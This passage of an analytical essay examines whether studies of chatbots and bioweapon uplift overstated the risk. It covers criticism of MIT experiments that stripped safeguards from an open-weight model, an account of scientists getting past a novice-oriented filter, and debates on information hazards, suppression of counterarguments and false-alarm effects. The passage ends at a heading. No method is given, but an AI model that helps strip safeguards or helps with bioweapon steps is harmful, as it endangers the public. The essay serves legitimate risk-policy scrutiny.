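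The normal version almost always refused, while the altered one almost always tried to help. All but one participant found the altered version much more helpful. None of them got all the information they would have needed, though one came very close, and they lost a lot of time to facts and references the model had invented. Where participants had missed something, the researchers asked the model themselves and found that it could answer. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because a large part of a beginner's difficulty is not knowing exactly what to ask.

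Gopal and colleagues compared a model with safeguards to one without. The comparison shows convincingly that people can cheaply remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and that doing so changes what the model will say. It can't show uplift, because none of the 17 participants did the same task with only a search engine. To mark the participants' work, the researchers had mapped out several routes from published sources, so experts could certainly find the information, but nobody knows how much of it the beginners would have found without the model.

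### What the researchers conceded

Within weeks of the second study's release, one of its co-authors answered the criticism in the comments under the name a_g, without claiming to speak for the whole team. The team had discussed adding a group with only a search engine but decided against it. The co-author agreed that without such a group, it "does not follow from the paper" that current open models significantly increase the risk of bioterrorism by non-experts.

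The co-author stood by the main claim, which was about future models. On this view, people who say the information is already on the internet misunderstand what a chatbot is for. Beginners in a laboratory constantly have questions, such as how to check whether an experiment has worked. They used to ask a senior student and can now ask a chatbot, which makes it more like a cheap private tutor than a library. a_g also asked the sceptics whether they would bet that language models will have roughly no effect on pharmaceutical research in the next three to ten years and, if not, what makes weapons research different.

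1a3orn only partly answered this question, replying that language models might speed up laboratory work for honest scientists and terrorists alike, as a spreadsheet does, and that the world would probably gain overall. 1a3orn added that hosted models will also answer innocent-sounding laboratory questions, so a rule for open models alone wouldn't stop anyone from asking them. Both points concern what governments should do, and neither gives a reason to think that the tutor would be useless to a weapon-maker.

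Gopal and colleagues had tried to answer the objection in their paper. They wrote that models make it quicker to understand the information and to judge whether a plan is feasible, that they weren't claiming the information was otherwise unattainable, and that "Ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior." 1a3orn rewrote the passage as if search engines had only just appeared, replacing language models with "Google search" and the internet with printed journals. The new version reads just as well, but hardly anyone would conclude from it that governments should outlaw search engines. The parody shows that the argument can't support a restriction until someone says how large the effect is, though it doesn't prove that search engines are harmless.

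If the claim was about future models, the purpose of the experiment is unclear. a_g, a co-author, called this "not an unreasonable criticism" and said the team could perhaps have made the same case without an experiment. But people outside the field, particularly in policy, often don't grasp that a chatbot can help a beginner, and a_g thought a demonstration made this clearer than a bare statement from experts would have. The demonstration therefore illustrated something the team already believed, and a policymaker could easily take it for a measurement.

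1a3orn had complained more generally that none of the public research in the trail could have come out in favour of open models. Even if all 17 participants had failed badly, the team could still have written that future models would do better, and might have been right. A study with a comparison group can produce evidence against the risk, because the people with the chatbot may do no better than the others. Researchers have since run such studies, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) is a recent attempt to measure uplift among novices.

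The criticism also changed the paper slightly. The first abstract warned about releasing the parameters of "advanced" models, and the revised one says "future, more capable" models, but the conclusion is otherwise just as firm. Critics had also complained that the team was blaming the model for what it had learned from extra training on virology papers. The revision states that this training made no appreciable difference, though 1a3orn pointed out that the paper described no experiment that would show this. People who had cited the studies didn't necessarily hear about the admission or the clearer wording.

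### What the critic got wrong

Many people who replied to *Propaganda or Science* agreed that the evidence was poor. One of them, a co-author of the policy paper, thought the post's criticism of the biological literature was valid. Several others thought the post also exaggerated.

1a3orn's post opens by describing the policy paper as an argument for banning powerful open models, but the proposal was more limited. Seger and colleagues wanted developers to assess the risks before release and consider alternatives such as releasing a model in stages, and they wanted governments to step in where the stakes were high enough. In a footnote, they "do not claim that existing models are already too risky" and make no prediction about the next generation. When a commenter pointed this out, 1a3orn conceded that the post should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models,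 but cited another passage, which calls it "prudent to assume" that the next generation could be capable enough to pose extreme risks. A government that took that advice would act as if the paper had made the prediction. The paper doesn't make clear which models it is about, and that is the point that matters most to a legislator.

The post also wrongly implied that the second MIT team, Gopal and colleagues, wanted to make open models a crime. They had proposed that developers who release a model's parameters be liable for catastrophes it contributed to, and that they have to insure themselves, much as the owners of nuclear power plants do. If independent tests showed that a model was harmless, its insurance would be cheap. 1a3orn replied that such a rule in 1995 would have prevented nearly all open-source software, so it amounted to a ban. That seems right for volunteers with no money, but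 less so for a company like Meta, which spent millions of dollars training Llama 2.

Other commenters thought the post made the danger look too small. It compared the benefits of open models with the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, and suggested that faster cures for several cancers could be worth a hundred such attacks. But the people who worry most about biological risk are thinking of a pandemic, which could kill millions. 1a3orn answered that the cited papers had used anthrax as an example, which was true but doesn't make anthrax the right measure of the worst case. One commenter also asked how likely it was that a model able to speed up cancer cures would be no help to a terrorist, and the reply began with "Fair point".

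People also disagreed about what it means for information to be already available. A person can learn online how to build a website, but that takes hours, and asking a chatbot to write the code is much easier. Small inconveniences put off a surprising number of people, and there is no obvious reason to expect would-be terrorists to be more persistent. This weakens the demand that a model provide something people can't get elsewhere, but only to a degree. Unlike someone who has working code for a website, someone with clear instructions for a biological weapon still has to make it.

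A supporter of open models warned that arguing AI is no use for making biological weapons was "ultimately a losing argument", because AI is becoming useful for nearly everything. Open models would need a better defence, for instance that they help weapon-makers no more than they help everyone else. Anyone whose defence relied on the weakness of 2023 models would now need a new argument.

The post's harshest charge was about money. 1a3orn listed grants from Open Philanthropy, a large funder associated with the effective altruism movement, to many of the organisations in the citation trail, including about 1.4 million dollars for SecureBio, where several of the MIT authors worked, and at least 5 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which published the policy paper. 1a3orn suggested that either the funder had sincerely wanted to know whether open models were dangerous and the researchers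 had forgotten the control group, or it had paid for citations to support a policy it already favoured.

Someone who worked at another organisation funded by Open Philanthropy replied that the funder hardly ever asked for particular projects. Open Philanthropy had also supported the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the post cites a researcher from there to argue against the warnings. Funding could still have a subtler effect if a funder chooses people who already share its worries and they then cite each other. But the faults 1a3orn found in the work are real regardless of who funded it.

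### Where a weapon-maker gets stuck

Later critics said more about what a convincing warning would need. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and colleagues wanted anyone who calls an open model dangerous to describe the threat, how large it already was without such models, and how well existing defences deal with it. The next step is to assess the marginal risk, meaning the risk the model adds, and how hard it would be to defend against. They concluded that the existing research was insufficient to do this for open models. They also thought that people often disagreed because they had studied different parts of the problem. The MIT researchers and 1a3orn are a fair example, since the researchers had shown that a model without safeguards will help, and 1a3orn wanted to know how much the help was worth.

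In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Aidan Peppin and colleagues criticized weak threat models, which are accounts of who would do what, in which order, to cause harm. They argued that researchers need a sound threat model and a reliable way to test it before they can say whether AI raises the risk. The studies they reviewed were often speculative, or limited in their methods and openness. They concluded that the AI models of the time posed no immediate risk. This claim is stronger than saying that nobody had shown a risk, and a review of poor studies can hardly establish it. But they also recommended better experiments, so by the standard Stephen Casper and his co-authors suggest, nobody can fairly accuse them of using doubt to delay.

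Michael Montague is more specific about the difficulty. According to 1a3orn's summary of a Future of Humanity Institute paper, evidently Montague's, developing a weapon is a far bigger obstacle than knowing how to make one. Developing any product means making a version, testing it, finding out what is wrong and trying again. Testing is the hard part for a weapon-maker, who needs facilities and time and mustn't attract attention. A chatbot can suggest what to test but can't provide the result. 1a3orn was puzzled that people so worried about biological weapons had ignored an argument that might have relieved them.

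The argument is strongest against warnings about newly designed agents, because nobody knows what these will do until someone tests them. It is less reassuring about pathogens that scientists have already studied. Its strength also depends on who does the testing. a_g pointed to the spread of automated laboratories and companies that run experiments for customers, which may let people buy experiments they can't do themselves. How far that is possible depends on whether those companies screen the requests they receive.

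Abi Olvera, who interviewed biosecurity practitioners in 2026, sees the number of obstacles as a reason for calm. An attacker has to get through many difficult steps, and multiplying the chances of success at each one gives a very small number. The arithmetic is right, but it depends on some strong assumptions. For an invented plan with five steps, each with a 30 percent chance of success, the chance of completing the plan varies a great deal with those assumptions.

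| Assumption | Chance of completing all five steps |
| --- | --- |
| Independent steps, one try at each | 0.24% |
| AI doubles the chance at one step | 0.49% |
| AI doubles the chance at every step | 7.8% |
| No AI, but up to three independent tries at each step | 12% |
| No AI, one try, but one attacker in ten passes each step 90% of the time and the rest about 23% | 6% |

In the last row, the average chance at each step is still 30 percent, so an expert who knew only about that step would give the same number as before. But the less able attackers drop out early, so those who reach the later steps are mostly the more able ones. Multiplying gives the right answer only if each number is the chance of passing a step for someone who has already passed the earlier ones. Practitioners who each know one part of the process will find that chance hard to estimate.

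Repeated tries also make a large difference, though probably less than the table suggests. Someone who failed for lack of skill is likely to fail again for the same reason, and each new try costs money and risks discovery. A tutor might be most valuable after a failed try, because it could help the attacker understand what went wrong. But a list of steps may leave some out, and each missing step makes success less likely.

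The main weakness of multiplying the chances for each step is that it treats AI as helping with one step at a time. A chatbot that helps with planning, purchasing and troubleshooting raises several of those chances at once, and the improvements multiply. Doubling two of the five chances makes success four times as likely, and doubling all five makes it 32 times as likely. Yet if Montague is right that testing is by far the hardest step, AI may barely raise the smallest chance, and the final chance would remain tiny. Multiplying the steps can't settle the argument, but it is still useful because people have to say which steps they think AI will make easier.

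### Looking for the wrong attacker

Overstatement may also do harm by directing attention to the wrong people. Hersman and Nelson argued in 2026 that the debate about AI concentrates on the lone amateur and neglects states and organised groups. Filippa Lentzos raised a related worry in 2019, before the debate about chatbots. In an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, she asked whether "splashy philanthropy" would lead biosecurity specialists to focus on the wrong risks. She worried that a single rich funder, Open Philanthropy, could draw a small field towards extreme but unlikely catastrophes. This complaint about the money is more plausible than 1a3orn's darker explanation, because researchers will naturally study what they can get grants for, even if nobody wants a particular result.

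Anthropic's September cases give this argument some support, since a filter aimed at novices did little to hinder trained scientists working on toxins. It would have done just as little against a state programme that sent the same requests.

The charge is less fair to the literature that 1a3orn examined. The speculative essay in the citation trail used a Japanese cult, al-Qaeda and the Iraqi government as examples, and the cult's chief scientist had a doctorate in virology. An organisation like that, with money and some training but not enough skill, may have more to gain from a good tutor than either a lone amateur or a state. Some of the remedies proposed for amateurs would also hinder groups. Soice and colleagues recommended that every company screen the DNA it makes, which would make things harder for anyone who has to order DNA, though much less so for a state that can make its own.

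It is also unclear how much concern about amateurs diverts attention from other threats. Intelligence agencies and diplomats watch for state programmes, and most of them wouldn't be testing chatbots if they stopped. Competition for time and money is more direct inside an AI company, where the same few specialists decide which users and requests a filter should catch, and among researchers who apply to the same funders. To show real harm, a critic would have to find a programme to counter state bioweapons that lost money or staff because of concern about amateurs.

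## Whether counterarguments should be kept out of public view

To answer a warning convincingly, a writer often has to explain where an attacker would get stuck. Montague does this in general terms in the point about testing. A more detailed version would persuade more readers, but an attacker might also learn from it. Some people who work on biosecurity would therefore keep certain counterarguments, even correct ones, out of public view.

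### True information that does harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) gave this worry its standard definition in *Information Hazards*. An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom deliberately excluded harm from false information, so anyone who calls a reassuring argument an information hazard concedes that it is true. Someone who thinks the argument is false needs a different reason to keep it quiet, and could refute it instead.

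Bostrom distinguishes several ways in which information can be dangerous. Specific data, such as a weapon's blueprint, are a data hazard. A general idea is an idea hazard if a capable person could work out the details from it. Drawing attention to facts can be an attention hazard even if they are already published, because an attacker has to find out which of the many ways to do harm are worth trying, and experts who discuss one at length shorten that search.

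A rebuttal seldom contains dangerous data, but it can show an attacker where to spend money. For example, a biologist might answer a warning by explaining that most of the steps are manageable but one particular step defeats nearly everyone. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that when a harmful project needs several pieces of information, the piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous. A rebuttal that only names the hard step doesn't tell anyone how to do it. The danger is greater if the biologist explains exactly why earlier attempts failed, since that may suggest how to correct them.

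The harm from publishing a counterargument also depends on who is likely to read it. If the only plausible attackers are a few sophisticated ones, publishing something easy to discover does little harm, according to Lewis and colleagues, because those attackers probably know it already. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, most of them may not find even an easy insight on their own. A rebuttal that would teach a state programme nothing could therefore still help a novice, and most warnings about chatbots are about novices.

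Lewis and colleagues add that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. But they also say that information that clarifies the size of a hazard is very valuable. A good rebuttal provides such information, so their advice supports publishing it and being careful about how.

### One careless author

Withholding counterarguments works only if nearly everyone does it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) imagine a group of scientists who accidentally create a more dangerous form of HIV. Most think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon everybody knows the details. That scientist meant well and had made the most optimistic estimate of the consequences.

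This is called the unilateralist's curse, and a small model shows how it works. An action has a true value that nobody knows. Each person estimates it with an independent random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Nobody is selfish or biased, and each person acts if their own estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1, the action does harm, but a single person will misjudge it as beneficial about 16 percent of the time. If N people can each act alone, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.84^N, which is roughly 50 percent with four people, 82 percent with ten and 97 percent with twenty.

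Hundreds of people could write a detailed rebuttal of an AI biosecurity warning. If a rebuttal would help attackers more than it helps everyone else, somebody will probably misjudge it and publish. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should pool what they know before acting, although that may be impossible when the dispute is over whether to share the information. They could also ask what they would believe if everybody else had decided against acting. In one version of the model, with four people, each should then act only if their estimate of the action's value is at least one standard deviation above zero. Or they could keep their own opinion but defer to the group, for example by accepting a majority vote.

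The published version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, concedes that history may not support this advice. Much progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries would have stopped them if they could. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, takes up this concession. The original paper answers that people may remember the mavericks who turned out to be right and forget the others, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that a bias toward it was useful.

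The second answer matters for rebuttals. The authors accept that where a group already leans against acting alone, following their principle would make that bias worse. Anyone invoking the curse should therefore first find out whether people who study biological risk publish too freely or too little. The model also assumes that people's errors are independent. Researchers who have all read the same cautious guidance, or depend on the same funder, may make the same mistakes, in which case consulting more of them adds little.

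A similar problem arises when any one person can block something. The 2013 paper gives the example of a committee that can't meet unless every member attends, so the most pessimistic member decides for everyone. An editor, a forum moderator or the only funder in a small field can have a similar veto over a useful rebuttal.

The unilateralist's curse applies equally to people who publish warnings. Anyone who appears on television can announce that biological weapons are easy to make, no matter how many colleagues would rather they didn't.

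### What al-Zawahiri learned from his enemies

On 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote to Muhammad Atif, the head of its military committee, about biological and chemical weapons. He said that al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy had done this, in his account, by worrying aloud again and again about how simple they were to make from ordinary supplies. A journalist later bought the computer that held the message, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qaida's Anthrax Program* reproduces part of it.

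The Center suggests that this enemy may have been William Cohen, the American defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a bag of sugar on television to show how little anthrax it would take to devastate Washington. George Tenet, who directed the CIA at the time of the message, thought instead that al-Qaeda became interested after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Both accounts could be partly true, since the cult's attack also helped prompt the public warnings. Al-Zawahiri had no obvious reason to mislead a colleague about where he got the idea, though people are often wrong about what influenced them.

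Al-Zawahiri remembered a claim that the weapons were easy to make, which is the opposite of a downplaying argument. If American officials had said publicly that such weapons were difficult and unreliable, al-Qaeda might have paid less attention, or might have ignored them. There is no comparable memo from a group that gave up after hearing that an attack was hard, and there probably never will be, because people rarely write down why they didn't start something.

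Lewis and colleagues describe an older case. When Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan concluded that those powers must think the weapons useful, and went on to develop and use its own. The attention hazard came from a treaty meant to prevent the danger. A public statement that the weapons had little military value might have done less harm, though it would have made the treaty harder to justify.

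*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from RAND's Meselson Center, draws a different lesson from the same al-Qaeda episode. It treats the programme as a warning about unrestricted scientific publication, because al-Zawahiri had consulted books and journals. He also praised them, but he was already interested when he turned to them, and by his own account the warnings had prompted that interest. Anyone who wants to keep rebuttals out of public view because they might inform an attacker should be at least as careful with warnings, including warnings that a chatbot now makes the work easy.

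There are still reasons to warn the public about the risk. Officials can't fund defences against a danger they never mention, and by 2026 the idea that AI might help make a biological weapon has appeared in so many newspapers that one more article does little to spread it. The balance of benefit and harm may be different for a claim that one specific method has suddenly become easy.

### Details, conclusions and disapproval

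People use "suppression" to mean leaving out technical detail, holding back a conclusion, or making someone reluctant to speak, and these practices should be considered separately.

Withholding technical detail is the easiest restriction to defend, and it doesn't prevent anyone from saying that the risk is small. Esvelt showed a newspaper some of his chatbot conversations and withheld others. The RAND framework would allow some risky projects to continue with limits on publishing their methods or data. Axios reported in February 2026 that more than 100 researchers had endorsed a plan to govern certain biological data much as hospitals handle sensitive health records.

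Most downplaying arguments don't need dangerous detail. 1a3orn's complaint about missing control groups requires no knowledge of virology. A trial can report how many people succeeded with and without a chatbot, without describing what they did. An attacker also learns nothing from suspicions about a company's motives or a comparison with natural pandemics. Only the argument that the real obstacles lie elsewhere comes close to being an information hazard, and it can usually be made as generally as Montague makes it.

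Sometimes, though, outsiders can't check a conclusion without the details. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing treatments apparently didn't neutralise. They asked to publish without the genetic sequence, and the journal agreed, because there was no remedy yet. Withholding the sequence seemed responsible, but it limited who could work on a remedy and kept the people best able to correct the claim from doing so. When other laboratories eventually got samples, their tests contradicted the alarming claims about both the sequence and the treatments. Lewis and colleagues take this as a sign that too much caution can make a risk harder to assess.

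Withholding a conclusion is much harder to justify. Suppose a team finds that a new model gives novices no measurable help, but doesn't publish the finding because legislators might relax. An attacker would learn from it only that the model isn't worth using. The team is withholding a true result because it distrusts how the public would respond. Bostrom's definition is broad enough to cover this, since complacency is a harm. But he also notes that when the danger comes from partial information, the best response may be to provide more information. The team could publish the result and state its date, which model the team tested and which attackers it didn't study.

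The third practice is social pressure, which needs no rule and leaves little evidence. On a forum that sorts posts by votes, a few early downvotes can make a post hard to find. Specialists who privately agree with a critic may say nothing because they don't want colleagues to think them reckless. Readers also downvote bad posts, so a rebuttal's unpopularity isn't evidence of suppression. An outsider can't easily tell whether a rebuttal was suppressed or was simply bad.

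People can use the unilateralist's curse to press others not to criticise institutions. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, a participant in an online discussion cited Bostrom's paper as an argument against blog posts that attacked the credibility of the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the one institution able to respond. Another participant doubted that the general public read the blog. The posts contained no dangerous biology. The first participant was applying an argument about laboratory secrets to criticism of officials, at a time when some of the officials' advice was wrong.

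Bostrom's paper quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who thought that people inside a culture of secrecy learn to use it for their own advancement. Bostrom adds that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders say nobody else may examine their work. He also describes a norm hazard, the risk that convenient exceptions will weaken the habit of telling the truth. He doesn't conclude that openness is always best, and he leaves the choice of policy undecided.

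Suppression may also draw attention to what it is meant to hide, which is known as the Streisand effect. An attacker who notices that experts are hiding something may infer that it is valuable, and banned books often gain readers. Nonlinear, an organisation that sets up projects to reduce long-term risks, points out in its summaries of the literature that nobody knows how common the effect is, because successful suppression goes unnoticed. This uncertainty is also a reason to doubt claims that suppression works.

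### Complaints from inside the field

A researcher funded by Open Philanthropy, who supports a good deal of secrecy in biosecurity research, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the community's fear of information hazards had damaged its ability to think. The researcher added that the harm from dangerous information was real and that the post was not a call for less caution.

The main complaint was that junior people adopt the conclusions of a few senior people without seeing the reasons. They do this because senior people disagree over what counts as hazardous, and asking questions to find out may itself be hazardous. According to the post, Open Philanthropy effectively controlled entry to this part of the field at the time, and its staff were unusually cautious and had little time to explain their reasoning. An anonymous researcher described a "gospel" of approved projects, such as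 protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light, that newcomers focused on without exploring others.

The post applies this to protective equipment. Powered respirators for 1 percent of the world's population, about 80 million people, would cost 40 billion dollars at 500 dollars each, before storage, and would last only around five years. To justify that, advocates have to argue that a pandemic could be bad enough to need them and that ordinary masks wouldn't be enough. To persuade people, they would need to give details about new pathogens that they won't discuss. One commenter replied that the problem is smaller than it looks, because governments can justify most preparations by pointing to natural pandemics and laboratory accidents. But officials would then be approving a policy for reasons other than the advocates' main ones.

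The most serious accusation came from an anonymous mentor of the author, who said that advocates who can't disclose their reasoning can't invite scrutiny of it, and that this made others suspicious, "which is already leading to a backlash". Another contributor had spoken to a sympathetic professor who couldn't understand how anyone expected to solve a problem without being able to discuss its nature.

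The backlash is less well documented than the frustration. When a reader later asked for examples, people cited public criticism of the community's priorities, including Lentzos's article about splashy philanthropy. The reader noticed that Lentzos was complaining about a focus on unlikely events, not secrecy. A better example is David Thorstad, a philosopher who was writing a sceptical series on biological extinction risk. He asked prominent effective altruists what exactly the danger was, and they told him the details were too hazardous to share. He suggested they take their concerns to a government health agency or the CIA for an independent opinion. They declined, though one of them said they understood why he couldn't believe them.

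Thorstad then published his doubts without having heard the best case against them. Secrecy had made him more likely to publish a downplaying argument and had probably made the argument worse. The people who could have corrected him chose not to, perhaps for good reasons, so they have little basis for criticizing him as uninformed.

Some of the silence had ordinary causes unrelated to hazards. The head of biosecurity grants at another funder said the organisation could share much more if it overcame obstacles such as lack of time, worries about relations with donors, and public relations. Outsiders who hear "information hazard" can't tell whether the information is dangerous or just awkward to share.

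A similar dispute broke out under *Propaganda or Science*. An employee of SecureBio accepted that the published studies didn't show that current models raise the risk, but said that people in the field based their views partly on information they couldn't share. The employee added that if someone misinterprets a secret example, nobody outside can point out the mistake. 1a3orn replied that an organisation that wants laws passed based on secret information must make sure the reasoning it does show is beyond reproach. 1a3orn said it should also state what evidence would change its mind, and pay people who disagree with it to work on the question.

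The SecureBio employee answered that democracies often pass security laws on the basis of secrets, for example about nuclear weapons. They do, but legislators can usually question an intelligence agency in a closed hearing, and no equivalent hearing exists for a small non-profit. Another commenter recalled the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which governments had also supported with secret evidence. A closed review by people with no stake in the answer would help, and Thorstad had proposed something similar.

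### How a filter weakens true warnings

Selective publication changes what a reader should conclude, even if everything published is true. An invented example shows the size of the effect.

Suppose five teams each study whether AI helps people make biological weapons. If the risk is high, each study has an 80 percent chance of producing an alarming result. If the risk is low, the chance is 30 percent, because studies are imperfect. Given the level of risk, the results are independent. If a reader sees one study chosen at random and its result is alarming, they should multiply their odds of high risk by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. A reader who had thought high and low risk equally likely would now think high risk 73 percent likely.

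Now suppose that those who control publication always release an alarming study if there is one, and never a reassuring one. The reader sees the same study, but the chance that at least one of the five looks alarming is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97 percent, if the risk is high, and 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent, if it is low. The ratio is about 1.2, so the undecided reader should move only to 55 percent. With twenty studies, at least one would almost certainly look alarming whether the risk was high or low, and the reader would learn practically nothing from seeing it.

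| What the reader sees | What the odds should become, starting from even |
| --- | --- |
| One alarming study, chosen at random | 2.7 to 1 for high risk |
| One alarming study, with an even chance that a filter is in use | 1.6 to 1 for high risk |
| One alarming study, with a filter certainly in use | 1.2 to 1 for high risk |
| All five studies, four of them alarming | 14 to 1 for high risk |
| All five studies, two of them alarming | 6 to 1 for low risk |

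With the filter, the public can't distinguish the last two situations, since both produce a single alarming study. Withholding the reassuring result therefore also removes most of the value of the alarming ones. If four of the five studies were alarming, publishing the fifth would have made the case for high risk far more persuasive.

The second row matters most in practice, because few readers know for certain that a filter exists. A reader who thinks it as likely as not that one exists should still discount the study heavily. This differs from the false-alarm effect, in which people respond less after earlier warnings didn't come true, because here a sensible audience discounts the warnings even if every one is accurate.

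Readers who don't suspect a filter, by contrast, are more likely to be misled by it. If the risk is low, a randomly chosen study would mislead them 30 percent of the time, and a filtered one would mislead them 83 percent of the time. A company that releases only reassuring results misleads such readers in the other direction. A randomly chosen reassuring study should shift the odds towards low risk by a factor of 3.5, but by a factor of only about 1.5 if the company would have hidden every alarming study.

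Nobody has shown that biosecurity research works like this. Sceptical papers such as those by Kapoor and Peppin do appear, and researchers who leave out a study's methods but report its result haven't created the filter. The example applies to people who would hold back conclusions. They would have to keep this secret from their audience, which would be right to trust them less if it found out.

### Masks and the origin of COVID-19

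In two cases early in the COVID-19 pandemic, experts or officials discouraged a conclusion for reasons that weren't purely scientific.

In February 2020, the US surgeon general told Americans to stop buying masks because they were "NOT effective" in protecting the general public. He said in the same message that health workers needed them, and many people noticed that the two claims seemed inconsistent. On 3 April the CDC began recommending cloth face coverings for everyone, partly because of new evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus. But Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease specialist, said in June that officials had also worried about running out of masks for hospitals. Officials could have explained that concern at the start and asked people to leave the masks for nurses.

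Most people followed the new advice on masks despite the reversal. The Pew Research Center found that 65 percent of American adults regularly wore a mask in shops in early June 2020, and 85 percent in August. Many places had made masks compulsory by then, so the figures don't show that trust survived, but they make it hard to argue that the earlier advice made the new advice ineffective.

The dispute over the virus's origin lasted longer. In February 2020, 27 scientists signed a statement in *The Lancet* that condemned "conspiracy theories" suggesting that the virus did not have a natural origin. The statement didn't mention that Peter Daszak, who organised it, led a group that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The journal published a fuller disclosure in June 2021. In March 2020 Kristian Andersen, the virologist who later called Anthropic's five cases basic biology,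 wrote with four colleagues in *Nature Medicine* that they did not believe "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible". Private messages that congressional investigators released in 2023 showed that the five scientists had taken the possibility of a laboratory escape seriously only weeks earlier. Andersen has said that he changed his mind because of the evidence. His critics think the paper sounded more certain than its authors had reason to be.

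For a few months in 2021, Facebook removed posts claiming that the virus was man-made. It stopped in May, the same month that 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that both a natural and a laboratory origin remained possible. American intelligence agencies have since disagreed about its origin, mostly with low confidence. The scientists who dismissed a laboratory origin may still be right. But once people learned that doubters risked being called conspiracy theorists, the apparent agreement among experts was much weaker evidence, for the same reason as the filtered study.

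It is difficult to say how this affected trust. Pew's surveys found that the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87 percent in April 2020 to 73 percent in October 2023, then rose slightly to 76 percent a year later. School closures, vaccine mandates and party politics could also have affected confidence during that period, and nobody can separate their effects from those of masks or the laboratory dispute.

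A 2021 experiment gives better evidence about the mechanism. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues showed more than 13,000 people in Denmark and the United States different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. Openness about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it, but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make them more willing, and it lowered trust. Officials are therefore sometimes right to fear that candour will reduce support in the short run. But the health authorities wanted people to feel safe, whereas those who would withhold a reassuring result about AI biosecurity want people to stay worried. Nobody seems to have tested how people react when they discover that such a result was withheld.

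## Whether overstated warnings weaken later ones

Critics of exaggerated warnings about AI and biology fear that people will ignore later ones. If the danger described in the overstated papers of 2023 never appears, legislators may be harder to persuade when there is better evidence. Researchers have tested versions of this "cry wolf" effect for more than forty years, mostly using electric shocks and bad weather as the threats, and their results are mixed.

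### Shocks, sirens and tornadoes

In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described a long series of laboratory experiments on the false-alarm effect. He told volunteers that they would soon get an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again. Physical signs of fear, such as a faster heartbeat, were weaker the second time. In other experiments, he varied the spacing of the warnings, the probability of the threat and people's chances to protect themselves. He also tried to restore credibility by explaining why the alarm had been false.

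Breznitz showed that false alarms make people less afraid, but people who are less afraid may still take shelter. People can also remain afraid but become less willing to act. In Carnation, a town in Washington State, an evacuation siren has gone off by mistake many times. "I just don't trust it anymore," one resident told the magazine Nautilus. She said she would still feel a rush of panic if it sounded, but would wait to find out whether the danger was real.

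Tornadoes provide far more data, because American forecasters issue thousands of warnings and about three in four are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used differences in this proportion between places to study deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004. Where the proportion was one standard deviation higher, roughly the typical gap between an area and the average, they found that expected deaths from a tornado were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher. They also concluded that forecasters couldn't save lives simply by warning more readily, because the extra false alarms would cause about as many casualties as the extra warnings prevented.

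These are large effects, but Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and didn't observe how people responded to warnings. Black and Ashley point out in *The Relationship between Tornadic and Nontornadic Convective Wind Fatalities and Warnings* that Simmons and Sutter therefore had no direct evidence that false alarms made warnings less credible. Something else could produce the same pattern. In parts of the South, many tornadoes strike at night in hilly, forested country where nobody sees them. Forecasters may then record a correct warning as a false alarm, and tornadoes at night are also more dangerous because people are asleep. Simmons and Sutter allowed for other differences between tornadoes, but it is hard to be sure they allowed for enough.

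Surveys have produced more reassuring results. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 adults in 12 southeastern states and matched their answers to five years of local warning records. On average, about 87 percent of the warnings in a respondent's county had been false alarms, but respondents estimated 39 percent, and their estimates did not correlate with the actual rates. People in counties with higher false alarm rates were no less likely to say they had taken shelter or collected supplies after a warning.

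When asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58 percent of respondents said they would be more likely to listen to later warnings and follow directions. But 44 percent said they would be more critical of those warnings, and 55 percent would look for more information before deciding whether to act. Respondents mostly reported relief and gratitude after a false alarm, and no more anger than during the warning itself.

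Oddly, people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have taken shelter. Perhaps those who pay close attention to the weather notice more false alarms and also take more care. The survey relied on people's memory of what they had done. It also can't show how people would respond to a much more accurate system, because most of the counties had high false alarm rates. For about 30 percent of respondents, every recorded warning in their county had been false.

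An earlier survey of 804 people, which Lim and colleagues discuss, found that residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, even though they couldn't judge how common false alarms were. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) also concludes that warnings of hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time. On balance, false alarms probably do some harm, though many people still respond to warnings that are wrong three times out of four.

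### Giving people the odds

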